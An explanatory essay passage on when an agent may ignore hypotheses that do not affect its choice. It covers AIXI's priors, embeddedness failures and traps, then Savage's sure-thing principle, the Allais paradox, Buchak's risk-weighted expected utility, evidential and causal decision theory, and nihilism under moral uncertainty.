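### Does AIXI have to explain its own actions?

A later comment on Christiano's post argues that he misunderstood how AIXI measures simplicity. In Hutter's definition, each hypothesis receives the actions as input and has to predict only the observations and rewards, so the comment calls the actions "basically 'free'".

This doesn't remove the 10,000 bits by itself. Christiano also gives each model A's outputs as an input, and Model 1 is long because it must describe where those outputs enter the physical world. Another commenter notes that AIXI takes its outputs as given, but concedes that this "doesn't resolve the issue".

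Free actions do help Model 1 if A's behaviour is hard to predict. A's outputs affect the world and so affect what A later observes. Model 2 can predict those observations correctly only by calculating the outputs from physics, whereas Model 1 receives the outputs as input. If no program can do better than treating each output as a fair coin toss, every output with a visible effect halves Model 2's weight relative to Model 1's. After 10,000 such outputs the two models have equal weight, and soon afterwards Model 1 has far more. Model 3 loses weight relative to Model 1 in the same way, because nearly all of A's outputs have no effect under it either.

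Something like this is plausible for the ideal AIXI. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) explains that AIXI is too complex for any of its own hypotheses to compute what it will do, so Model 2 can't be a perfect predictor. But a version that runs on a computer is an ordinary program, so a correct physical model does predict every output.

The outcome then depends on whether A can recognise this. Christiano grants that A can't fully simulate a world that contains A. A can easily check nearly all of Model 1's predictions about the output wire, but only a few of Model 2's. It may treat the rest of Model 2's predictions as lucky guesses, which would lower Model 2's weight just as coin tosses would.

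He doubts that this would save A, because a sensible reasoner should give some fixed probability to the hypothesis that physics accounts for all the outputs. If that probability is 1%, Model 2 loses only a factor of 100, or about 7 bits, however many outputs A has not checked. People accept that their own behaviour follows from physical law even though they cannot simulate a brain. A might also observe its own circuits producing the signal.

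So the objection holds for an agent that nobody can build, but it is much less certain for a buildable one. For a buildable agent, Christiano's conclusion depends on which programs A can find, since odd models that A never considers have no effect on what it does.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

Christiano's worry fits better with an agent that has to explain its own actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study one they call joint AIXI, which tries to predict its actions, observations and rewards as a single sequence. According to Wyeth and Hutter, researchers had usually assumed that such an agent would fail, but nobody had proved it.

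Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment. In each round the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For certain sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that its next reward will match its next action. But no program can generate these sequences, and the proof lets an adversary pick them. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

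Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol in the sequence can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that if they are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. They think this probably doesn't extend to environments that involve chance.

We can't tell from either result whether such an agent would behave as erratically as A. Models 1 and 2 give the same predictions for everything A observes, so A could predict perfectly while giving almost all its weight to Model 2. The models differ only on what would have happened if A had acted differently, and the theorems are about predicting what follows the actions the agent actually takes.

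Joint AIXI also breaks an assumption behind the rule for neutral hypotheses. The proof that a neutral hypothesis can be ignored assumes that each hypothesis has the same weight whichever action the agent considers. Joint AIXI gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the action it is considering, so a hypothesis's weight depends on the action.

Wyeth proposes to repair joint AIXI's learning with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. With the oracle, the agent's hypotheses can also predict the agent's own behaviour, and standard theorems about learning apply again.

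The repaired agent can still misjudge actions it never tries. In one of Wyeth's examples, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but it would much rather stay where it is than drown, and it isn't certain that it will choose to swim once it is in the water. It may never jump in, and so never find out that it would have swum.

### Traps

Drowning is an example of a trap, an outcome that leaves an agent with no chance of ever doing well again. A hypothesis that contains a trap is not policy-neutral, because an agent that is still outside the trap does much better by staying out. Even a small weight on such a hypothesis can therefore decide the agent's choice. The hypothesis can look as if it makes no difference because all actions are equally bad once the agent is in the trap.

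The visitor with ten evenings in a town, whose hotel dinners are worth 5 each, would gain 0.03 on average by trying the restaurant next door. Now suppose there is a slight chance that its food would permanently destroy her sense of taste and make all ten dinners worth 0, a loss of 50. She should stay at the hotel if that chance is above 0.03 ÷ 50, or 0.0006. She learns nothing about the danger by eating at the hotel, so the chance doesn't fall however many dinners she has there.

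Leike and Hutter use a trap of this kind to show how badly AIXI can behave. They take any policy that a program can carry out, such as "do nothing", and describe an environment that behaves just like AIXI's usual mixture of hypotheses while AIXI follows the policy, but gives it a reward of 0 for ever once it deviates. They give this environment most of the weight and call the result the **dogmatic prior**, because AIXI then sticks to an arbitrary policy to avoid the trap.

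For example, suppose the trap environment has 100 times the weight of the usual mixture, so their weights are about 0.99 and 0.0099. Suppose also that "do nothing" has an expected value of 0.05, on a scale where getting the highest possible reward in every round is worth 1.

| What AIXI does | Value if the trap exists | Highest value under the usual mixture | Highest overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
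| Keeps doing nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Does anything else | 0 | 1 | 0.0099 |

(The first row assumes that AIXI never deviates later.)

AIXI does nothing, even if it is sure that some other action would bring the best possible rewards for ever if there were no trap. It changes its behaviour only if the expected reward from doing nothing falls very low, in this case to around a hundredth of the maximum. Experience doesn't help, because the trap environment and the usual mixture give exactly the same probabilities to everything AIXI sees while it does nothing, so the ratio of their weights stays at 100 to 1.

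Leaving out the trap would change the choice. The weight that affects the choice is 0.99 here and 0.999 in another of Leike and Hutter's examples. Under the 0.999 hypothesis in that example, AIXI's first action leads to a reward of either 1 for ever or 0 for ever. All other hypotheses share the remaining 0.001, so the first action determines the expected value of any policy to within 0.001. In the train example, the hypothesis that the buttons were fake also had a weight of 0.999, but it had no effect on the choice.

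Leike and Hutter also apply their theorem to a proposed measure of intelligence, which scores a policy by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a prior like AIXI's. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure uses a different prior.

If AIXI only predicted a sequence it couldn't affect, a strange prior would do limited harm, because changing the programming language that defines simplicity can change the number of mistaken predictions only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that an agent that chooses its own actions has no similar protection, because a bad prior can stop it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct it.

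They prove this with priors that they designed to cause trouble. Christiano claims more boldly that an ordinary preference for simple programs would be enough, and he supports this with rough estimates of program length rather than a proof. The theorem doesn't confirm his claim, but it does show that with some priors, no amount of experience would correct A.

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected rewards justify. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. With weights of 0.99 and 0.0099, in about one period out of a hundred the agent would act as if there were no trap. It would therefore soon stop doing nothing, and would either discover that there is no trap or, if there is one, fall into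 it.

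## Does the rule depend on how one makes decisions?

An agent that uses Thompson sampling acts on one hypothesis at a time instead of maximising expected utility, and this can make a neutral hypothesis matter. Suppose the passenger on the runaway train chose this way and gave 99% weight to the hypothesis that the buttons are fake. In 99 cases out of 100 she would act as if they were fake, and so might press either button or neither. If she left that hypothesis out, she would always press "eject".

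The proof that a neutral hypothesis cancels assumes that the decision-maker multiplies finite utilities by their probabilities and adds the results, and that the hypothesis has the same weight whatever she does. Some theories of rational choice replace this sum with a different rule, and one well-known theory lets the weight depend on the action. Someone who follows such a theory can end up choosing differently if she leaves out a neutral hypothesis.

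### The sure-thing principle

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, describes a businessman who is considering buying a property and believes that the next presidential election affects how good a purchase it would be. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. So he should buy, even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage calls this the sure-thing principle, and thinks that hardly any other principle of choice "finds such ready acceptance".

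The formal version is his axiom that an outcome two acts share should not affect the preference between them. The rule for neutral hypotheses is broader, since it applies whenever two acts have equal expected utilities under the hypothesis, but anyone whose preferences are transitive and obey the axiom has to accept the broader rule. Suppose such a person is indifferent between acts a and b if N is true, even though their outcomes differ. A third act, m, has the outcomes of b if N is true and those of a if N is false. Acts a and m differ only if N is true, and she is indifferent between them in that case, so she is indifferent between them overall. Acts m and b have the same outcomes if N is true, so her preference between them depends only on the other hypotheses. By transitivity, the same is true of her preference between a and b.

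(Savage assumes that mixed actions like m always exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out how strange some of them would be, such as an act that brings total bliss if a plague kills everyone and total misery otherwise.)

This argument uses the axiom twice and doesn't require numbers. If she rejects the axiom, she may be unable to ignore N even when all her actions have exactly the same outcomes under N.

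### The Allais choices

The best-known challenge to the axiom comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a lottery that draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random. A person chooses between gambles 1 and 2, and then, separately, between gambles 3 and 4.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
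| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because they don't want to risk a guaranteed million. Many of them also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because the chance of winning is almost the same and the prize is five times as large.

In each pair, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. If we ignore those tickets, gamble 1 becomes identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. A person who ignores them must therefore choose either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. The common preferences change when the shared prize falls from a million to nothing, so people with these preferences can't ignore the shared tickets, even though the hypothesis that one of tickets 12 to 100 will come up makes no difference to either choice.

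No set of utilities fits both preferences. If winning nothing has utility 0, gamble 1 has a higher expected utility than gamble 2 only if 0.11 × U($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U($5 million). Gamble 4 has a higher expected utility than gamble 3 only if 0.11 × U($1 million) is less than 0.10 × U($5 million).

Savage himself first chose gambles 1 and 4, in a version with prizes half as large. He then wrote the gambles out as tickets and asked whether he would swap an outright gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2.5 million. He decided he would not, so he changed his second choice from gamble 4 to gamble 3. He felt that he had corrected an error, and compared himself to a man who orders a radio with his new car because $93.85 seems small on top of $2,134.56, then realises that he would never spend that much on a radio if he already had the car. But Savage still felt drawn to his original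 preferences, and he accepted that anyone who kept them after thinking it through carefully would have to abandon or change the principle.

People can also violate the axiom because they dislike unknown probabilities. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are white or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a white one is, but would rather win it on "white or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Yellow pays nothing in both of the first two bets and $100 in both of the last two, and changing this shared payoff reverses their preference between red and white.

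### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that it can be rational to prefer gambles 1 and 4. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) explains her theory with the example of a man choosing between a stable job, with utility 4, and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the stable job's.

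One can also calculate this figure in steps, beginning with the worst outcome. The man is sure of at least 1. He has an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more than that, a 30% chance of at least another 2, and a 1% chance of another 1:

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

Buchak keeps these steps but replaces each probability p with r(p). The function r is the person's **risk function**, and it measures how much a benefit counts for her if she has a chance p of getting it. For outcomes with utilities u₁ to uₙ, in order from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

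REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

where pᵢ is the probability of getting outcome i or a better one. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely benefits count for less than their probability. The start-up then scores 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10, and the man takes the stable job. If r(p) is the square root of p, the start-up scores 4.88 and he joins it.

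To apply this to the Allais gambles, suppose that r(p) = p² and that the utilities are 0 for winning nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

| | Calculation | REU |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

Gamble 1 scores higher than gamble 2, and gamble 4 scores higher than gamble 3, as in the common preferences.

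Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that an outcome's weight in this theory depends on both its own probability and the probability of getting something strictly better. This is why the shared tickets matter. Someone who switches from gamble 2 to gamble 1 gains a million on ticket 1, which raises her chance of getting at least a million from 99% to 100% and adds 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 to her score. If she switches from gamble 4 to gamble 3, she also gains a million on ticket 1, but that chance rises only from 10% to 11%, which adds 0.11² − 0.10² = 0.0021. With either switch she loses 0.01 by giving up the larger prize on tickets 2 to 11, so only the first switch is worthwhile.

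She can't tell which gamble she prefers without knowing the shared prize. If its utility is below about 0.44, she prefers to take the risk on the first eleven tickets. Between about 0.44 and 1.06 she prefers the safe million, and above 1.06 she prefers the risk again. If the shared tickets pay $5 million, for example, the safe option scores 1.79 and the risky one 1.96. If she leaves the shared tickets out, she compares a certain million, which scores 1, with a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, which scores (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65. She then takes the risk, which is the wrong choice for her if the shared prize is a million.

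A hypothesis may also fail to be neutral for a risk-averse agent even though the actions have equal expected utility under it. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* describes a character called Rhoda, whose risk function is r(p) = p². She values a certain 50 at 50, but values a bet that pays 100 on heads and 0 on tails at only 25. If one action leads to the bet and the other to the certain 50 under some hypothesis, that hypothesis gives her a strong reason to prefer the second action.

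None of this changes the choice of the passenger whose buttons have a 99% chance of being fake. Suppose going over the cliff has utility 0, a safe landing 100 and self-destruction −10. With r(p) = p², "eject" scores 0.01² × 100 = 0.01, doing nothing scores 0 and "self-destruct" scores about −0.2, so she still presses "eject". That button is the best choice if the buttons work, and all her actions lead to the same outcome if they are fake. Any theory that ranks an action higher when it is sometimes better and never worse will give this result, as risk-weighted expected utility does here. Leaving out the shared outcomes becomes risky when different actions are best under different remaining hypotheses, as with ticket 1 and tickets 2 to 11.

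### Are such preferences reasonable?

Buchak regards decision theory as a theory of how to pursue one's aims, whatever they are. Two people can agree about how good and how likely each outcome is, and still disagree about how far a good chance of doing well makes up for a small chance of doing badly. She thinks rationality doesn't settle this disagreement. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, mentions a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which strongly suggests that reasonable levels of caution can't come entirely from extra money mattering less to people as they get richer.

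*Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) also cites surveys. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon asked people to make the Allais choices, then gave them one argument for following the sure-thing principle and one for the common preferences, and asked which was more logical. In his first experiment, 40% made the common choices and 80% picked the argument for those choices. In his second, which described the alternatives less numerically, about the same share made the common choices, but only 50% picked the argument for them. Other studies found that people tend to keep the common preferences after hearing the case against them, but are readier to give up circular preferences.

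The surveys are weaker evidence about *why* people choose as they do. The philosopher James Joyce suggests that people regard the certain million as already theirs, and then care too much about losing it. He and Buchak agree that this would be irrational. In Adam Oliver's 2003 study of health outcomes, 14 of 38 people showed the Allais pattern, and seven of those explained both choices. Two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons like Joyce's, and three mixed the two. People's choices also may not show how they ought to choose. Ahmed remarks in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that a mismatch between Savage's theory and actual practice "may be neither here nor there" normatively.

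Some philosophers and economists defend both the common preferences and expected utility theory by describing the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be much worse than getting nothing in a gamble that one expected to lose. Suppose getting nothing has utility −10 on ticket 1 in gamble 2, but 0 in gamble 4. Gamble 2 then has an expected utility of 0.01 × (−10) + 0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 = 0.99, just below that of gamble 1, while gamble 4 still has a higher expected utility (0.20) than gamble 3 (0.11).

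On this account the shared tickets are neutral, so she can cross them out after all, but she must take her utilities from the full problem. If she crosses out tickets 12 to 100 in the second choice and treats what is left as a new problem, she sees a certain million next to a gamble, imagines the disappointment, and wrongly chooses gamble 3.

Someone could also excuse any preferences by redescribing the outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome therefore allows two outcomes to have different utilities only if they differ in some way that justifies preferring one to the other. Whether disappointment is such a difference depends on what is worth caring about, which we can't determine from the mathematics.

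### Changing one's mind halfway

A more serious objection is that people with these preferences will disagree with their own later choices. In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs (2015) argues that they can end up with a plan that turns out worse than some available alternative in every state of the world.

Suppose someone with the risk function p² has to choose between gambles 1 and 2. Before she chooses, somebody offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven, and to give her a small gift, worth 0.005, if she listens. If the ticket isn't one of the first eleven, she will get a million whichever gamble she chooses. If it is, she will compare a guaranteed million, which she values at 1, with a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, which she values at 1.65, and choose gamble 2. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to taking gamble 2 with the gift, which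 she values at 0.9951 before she hears the answer. Refusing lets her take gamble 1, which she values at 1, so she refuses. But if she had accepted the offer and then chosen gamble 1, she would have been better off by the gift whichever ticket won.

Good's theorem guarantees that an expected utility maximiser never has a reason to turn down free information of this kind, let alone information that comes with a gift.

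In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak considers three ways of choosing over time. A naive chooser accepts the offer because she intends to choose gamble 1, but later changes her mind. Buchak agrees that choosing naively is irrational. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and refuses the offer, as in the example. A resolute chooser decides on the best plan at the start and sticks to it, so she accepts the offer and chooses gamble 1.

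Buchak denies that the better plan was ever available to sophisticated choosers. At the start, the person can't decide what she will do after hearing the news, any more than she could decide it for somebody else. Two people can each act sensibly, given what the other will do, and still bring about a result that both like less than another. Briggs replies that the better plan is available because the person can carry out every step of it, even if she can't choose all of it at any single moment. Buchak accepts that anyone who agrees with Briggs about this and thinks that rational people are sophisticated choosers must reject risk-weighted expected utility.

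Resolute choosers escape the objection, but they have to let possibilities they know to be false influence what they do. After a resolute chooser learns that the winning ticket is one of the first eleven, gamble 2 looks better to her, judged on the remaining tickets alone. She takes gamble 1 only because it was part of the best plan when tickets 12 to 100 could still win. An expected utility maximiser can ignore these shared tickets even before she learns that they have lost, while the resolute chooser still has to consider them afterwards.

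A similar objection concerns bets. In an example of Joyce's, Jacob has the risk function p² and measures utility in dollars. One bookmaker will sell him a bet for 10 cents that pays $1 if an event with a probability of 30% happens. Another will buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Jacob would make a certain 40 cents by accepting both offers. But he values the bet on its own at 0.3² dollars, or 9 cents, and wouldn't sell it for less than 1 − 0.7² dollars, or 51 cents, so he refuses both offers if he considers them separately. Buchak replies that if he knows both offers are coming, he should consider them together, and will then accept both. If he doesn't know about the second offer, missing the 40 cents is bad luck, not a mistake. Jacob therefore has to take his other bets into account to avoid missing the 40 cents, while an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would not.

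Using risk weights makes decisions harder to simplify. Thoma explains in *Decision Theory* that Savage distinguished "grand world" problems, which include everything that might matter to a person, from the smaller versions that people actually solve. Joyce holds that it is rational to solve a smaller version if one is justified in believing that it has the same solution. The cancellation proof can provide this justification for an expected utility maximiser when she leaves out a neutral hypothesis. Buchak says that people who use risk weights need to know more facts before they can decide, but she thinks this is a merit of her theory because those facts are relevant.

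Even a cash prize can be hard to simplify. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that a million dollars is a gamble, since it may lead to a better or a worse life. They replace each Allais prize with a bell-shaped spread of possible utilities, centred on 0, 1 and 2 respectively. If the spread is 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form pˣ gives both of the common preferences. Buchak replies that the spreads should be lopsided, because a million makes a bad life much less likely. If they are, and the gap between the two larger prizes is also smaller, r(p) = p² can give both preferences for spreads up to about 0.17. She admits that these figures are speculative, and adds that people considering the Allais choices probably treat the prizes as fixed goods.

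### When the action is evidence

Even people who maximise expected utility disagree about which probabilities to use. Suppose that if hypothesis N is true, every action gives −100, and if N is false, action a gives 10 and action b gives 9. Suppose also that N has a probability of 0.5 given that one does a, and 0.1 given that one does b.

**Evidential decision theory**, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended, weights each outcome by its probability given the action. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, presents it as an improvement on Savage's theory because it also covers cases where the probabilities of states vary with the act. It gives these values:

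EU(a) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10 = −45

EU(b) = 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9

So b is better. But if one leaves N out, a is better, by 10 to 9. N no longer cancels, because it contributes −50 to a's score and only −10 to b's. The value of N now matters too, and if it were above 7.75, a would be better even with N included. With a value of −100, quite a small difference in probability is enough to make b better. If N has a probability of 10% given b, its probability given a only has to be above about 10.8%.

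According to **causal decision theory**, what matters is why the probabilities differ. Suppose a is drinking coffee, b is drinking tea, and N is the hypothesis that the person already has an illness that will ruin her day. The illness makes people crave coffee, so choosing coffee is evidence of having it, but neither drink makes her any more or less ill. A causal decision theorist gives the illness the same weight for both drinks. If that weight is 0.3, coffee scores −23 and tea −23.7. Coffee is better for any weight below 1, so she can leave N out, whereas an evidential decision theorist with these probabilities would drink tea to avoid bad news about her health. (If she can feel the craving before she chooses, that may already tell her all that her choice would, and then the two theories agree.)

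The standard example of this disagreement is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if she expects a man to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects him also to take an open box containing $1,000. She has already made her prediction when he chooses. Whichever he chooses, there is a 90% chance that she predicted it correctly, and his utility is the number of dollars he gets. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, because that has an expected value of $900,000, compared with $101,000 for taking both. A causal decision theorist takes both, because he gets $1,000 more that way whatever the closed box contains.

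Now suppose the open box is empty. If the million is in the closed box, the agent gets it whether he takes one box or both, and if it isn't there, he gets nothing either way. Both hypotheses are therefore neutral, and a causal decision theorist is indifferent. But an evidential decision theorist still prefers to take only the closed box, because he expects $900,000 from doing so and $100,000 from taking both. He can therefore have a strong preference even when neutral hypotheses cover every possibility.

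He can safely leave out a neutral hypothesis if it has the same probability given each of his actions. The passenger meets this condition because pressing a button tells her nothing about the wiring. A more radical way to avoid the problem is to refuse to assign probabilities to one's own actions while deciding between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object to assigning them. Without these probabilities, the usual definition of "the probability of N given a" can't be applied, because it divides by the probability of a.

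Causal decision theory doesn't help if the action affects whether N is true. Savage's businessman could have this problem. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) re-examines his story using causal reasoning. Suppose the property is a newspaper, and owning it is worth 1 to him whoever wins the election. A Republican victory is worth another 10, and a Democratic victory nothing. If he buys the newspaper, its readers will turn against him, and the Republican's chance of winning will fall from 50% to 10%. Buying is then worth 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 and not buying is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, although he would prefer to own the newspaper whichever candidate wins.

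He should instead use hypotheses about how the result depends on what he does, such as "the Republican will win only if I don't buy". The same is true of the person choosing a drink if the coffee may be contaminated, so that drinking it can *make* her ill. She could divide the possibilities like this:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will be ill whatever she drinks | 0.1 | −100 | −100 |
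| She will be ill only if she drinks coffee | 0.4 | −100 | 9 |
| She will be well whatever she drinks | 0.5 | 10 | 9 |

This gives the original probabilities of illness, 0.5 with coffee and 0.1 with tea, and the original scores of −45 and −1.9. But "she will be ill" now covers two hypotheses, and only the first is neutral. If she leaves out the neutral hypothesis and renormalises, coffee scores about −38.9 and tea scores 9, so she still drinks tea.

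## What if the hypothesis says that nothing has value, or that value is infinite?

In the drinks example, coffee and tea both have utility −100 if she will be ill whatever she drinks. The cancellation proof relies on subtracting such a value from itself to get zero, which works only if the value exists and is finite.

The hypotheses so far have described how the world works. People can also be unsure what matters, and philosophers who study this usually treat moral theories as the hypotheses. A theory may give each option a choice-worthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. An option's expected value is then its average choice-worthiness across the theories, weighted by each theory's probability.

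### Zero, nothing and infinity

Suppose a runaway trolley is approaching a junction, and a woman at the switch has to send it left or right. She gives a weight of 0.01 to a theory on which left is worth 100 and right is worth 0. She gives the other 0.99 to a theory on which neither direction is better, which could be true in at least three ways.

| Under the 99% theory | Expected value of left | Expected value of right | Difference |
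|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions are worth 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither direction has a value | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Both directions are infinitely good | ∞ | ∞ | undefined |

If both directions are worth 0, the theory is neutral. She goes left, as she would if she left the theory out.

Having no value is different from having a value of zero. The number seven has no temperature, not a temperature of 0 degrees, so you can't average its temperature with that of a cup of tea. Similarly, if someone is 99% confident in a theory that assigns her options no value, not even zero, she has nothing to multiply by 0.99 and can't calculate their expected value.

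If both directions are infinitely good, they tie, because infinity plus the extra 1 for going left is still infinity. If she ignores the theory and goes left, she still picks one of the best options, but expected value gives her no reason to prefer it. This is odd, because left is better under one theory and leads to the same outcome as right under the other. She can avoid the tie by first finding the difference between the directions under each theory, then averaging those differences: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1. With a finite number of theories and finite values, this gives the same answer as the usual method.

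She could do the same when the directions have no value, but only if the difference between two things without value is zero. Much of the debate about nihilism is about whether that difference is zero.

### Ross's argument

Jacob Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, argues that we must reject "absolutely deflationary" theories as a basis for action, however probable they are. These are theories on which no option is ever better than another. Ross calls such a theory uniform if it makes all options equally good. Nihilism, as he defines it, holds that good and bad are illusions, so no two options are even equally good.

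The cancellation proof covers uniform theories with a finite value, but Ross needs another argument to cover nihilism. Tarsney (2018) quotes it in full in *Rejecting Supererogationism*. Ross imagines facing the choice at the junction with a weight of 0.99 for nihilism. The 1% theory gives him some reason to go left, so going left is the most rational option unless his belief in nihilism gives him a strong enough reason to go right. But if nihilism is true, neither direction is good or bad, so his belief in it gives him no reason to go either way, and he should go left.

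Ross avoids the undefined sum here by weighing reasons instead of adding up values. But for "relatively deflationary" theories, on which choices matter less than we usually think, he says one has to compare both how probable the theories are and how much is at stake under each. If a theory with 90% probability favours left by 1 and a theory with 10% probability favours right by 20, right is better, because 0.1 × 20 is more than 0.9 × 1.

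### Is "not comparable" the same as "equal"?

In *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill objects that Ross relies on a false principle. As Tarsney reports it, the principle is roughly that you should choose x over y if some theory you find possible favours x and none favours y.

Ignoring theories that don't rank two options can lead to circular choices. Suppose a donor can fund a hospital, a museum or a nature reserve, and takes three theories seriously. On the first, the hospital is better than the museum, and the reserve can't be compared with either. On the second, the museum is better than the reserve, and the hospital can't be compared with either. On the third, the reserve is better than the hospital, and the museum can't be compared with either. By the principle, the donor should choose the hospital over the museum, the museum over the reserve, and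 the reserve over the hospital.

MacAskill also argues that the principle conflicts with more plausible ones. Suppose the donor is 99% confident in a theory on which the reserve is better than the hospital by 100 and the museum isn't comparable with either. The remaining 1% of the donor's confidence is in a theory that ranks the hospital first, the museum second and the reserve third, with gaps of 1. The principle favours the hospital over the museum and the museum over the reserve. But someone who is almost certain that the reserve is far better than the hospital should surely not pick the hospital over the reserve.

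MacAskill therefore replaces the principle with a stricter one, which says that you should choose x over y if some theories favour x and all the others make x and y *equally* choice-worthy. Under this principle, the woman at the switch can disregard a uniform theory, but not nihilism.

Tarsney thinks the stricter principle can cover nihilism after all, if we use the philosopher John Broome's definition of equality. Broome counts x and y as equally good if neither is better than the other, everything better than y is also better than x, and y is better than everything that x is better than. If nihilism is true, nothing is better than anything, so any two options pass this test trivially. The donor's theories still fail the test. On the first theory, the hospital is better than the museum and the reserve isn't, so the hospital and the reserve don't count as equal, and the circle doesn't arise.

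The test has to consider more than the available options. Suppose someone must choose between careers as a clarinettist and a philosopher, and a theory makes them incomparable. If the test considered only these two careers, it would treat them as equal, since neither is better than the other. A slightly better career as a clarinettist shows that they are not equal, because it is better than the first clarinet career but not better than the career in philosophy.

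### A small chance of nihilism

Even if the woman at the switch gives nihilism a weight of only one in a million, she has to multiply that weight by a value that doesn't exist. A neutral hypothesis would drop out of the sum, but nihilism makes the whole sum undefined, however little weight it gets. MacAskill calls this infectiousness, and any theory that leaves options incomparable can cause it. MacAskill and Toby Ord accept in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that their rule applies only when theories give quantities that we can compare.

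One reply is to fill in the missing values in every possible way, and to call one option better than another only if it has the higher expected value however they are filled in. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, think this works for theories on which only some options are incomparable. The method fails if hardly any options are comparable. Suppose someone is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism, on which saving a hundred lives is worth 1,000,000 and curing a different person's headache is worth 1. They give the other 0.01% to a theory on which nobody can weigh one person's wellbeing against another's. One way to fill in that theory's values makes curing the headache worth a trillion and saving the hundred lives worth 1. Curing the headache then has an expected value of about 100 million, against about 1 million for saving the lives, so the method can't call saving the lives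 better.

The book argues that nothing justifies putting the trillion on the same scale as the utilitarian values. It rescales the theories so that their values have equal variance, a measure of how spread out they are. The incomparability theory can then favour the headache by at most about as much as utilitarianism favours the lives. Since utilitarianism is far more probable, saving the lives wins whatever values one fills in.

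This protects someone who thinks incomparability is unlikely, but it doesn't give Ross what he wants. With only two directions and equal variance, the gap between left and right has the same size, g, under both theories. If nihilism has weight w and we fill in its values so that they favour right, left leads by (1 − w)g − wg, or (1 − 2w)g, which is negative when w is above one half. At Ross's 99%, left comes out ahead if we fill in the values one way and right does if we fill them in the other way, so there is no verdict.

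Another method is to work out what each theory permits before combining the theories. Under nihilism, no option is better than another, so all are equally permissible, and nihilism makes no difference to the choice at any weight below 1. The donor's theories can still produce a circle over three separate choices between two projects. But if all three projects are available at once and the theories are equally likely, each project is permissible under two of the three theories, and the donor may fund any of them.

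So disregarding nihilism doesn't follow from expected value alone. Tarsney says that a requirement to maximise expected choice-worthiness would imply the broader dominance principle, but this is true only if we already give options with no value the same number. That seems reasonable to add for complete nihilism, since equal numbers don't introduce a preference that the theory lacks. It would be wrong for the donor's theories, because it would erase their comparisons between options.

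Even with this addition, the wider project would still face objections. Côté (2023) argues in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* that expected choice-worthiness is undefined under very minimal definitions of a moral theory, and that any theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results.

### Can one rely on a principle that is probably false?

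Tarsney worries more about another problem. Suppose only fundamental physical things exist, and reasons and obligations are not among them. Then no claim about what anyone should do is true, including "you should disregard nihilism". Someone who is 99% sure of this view can be at most 1% sure of that principle, and it seems strange that she must act on it.

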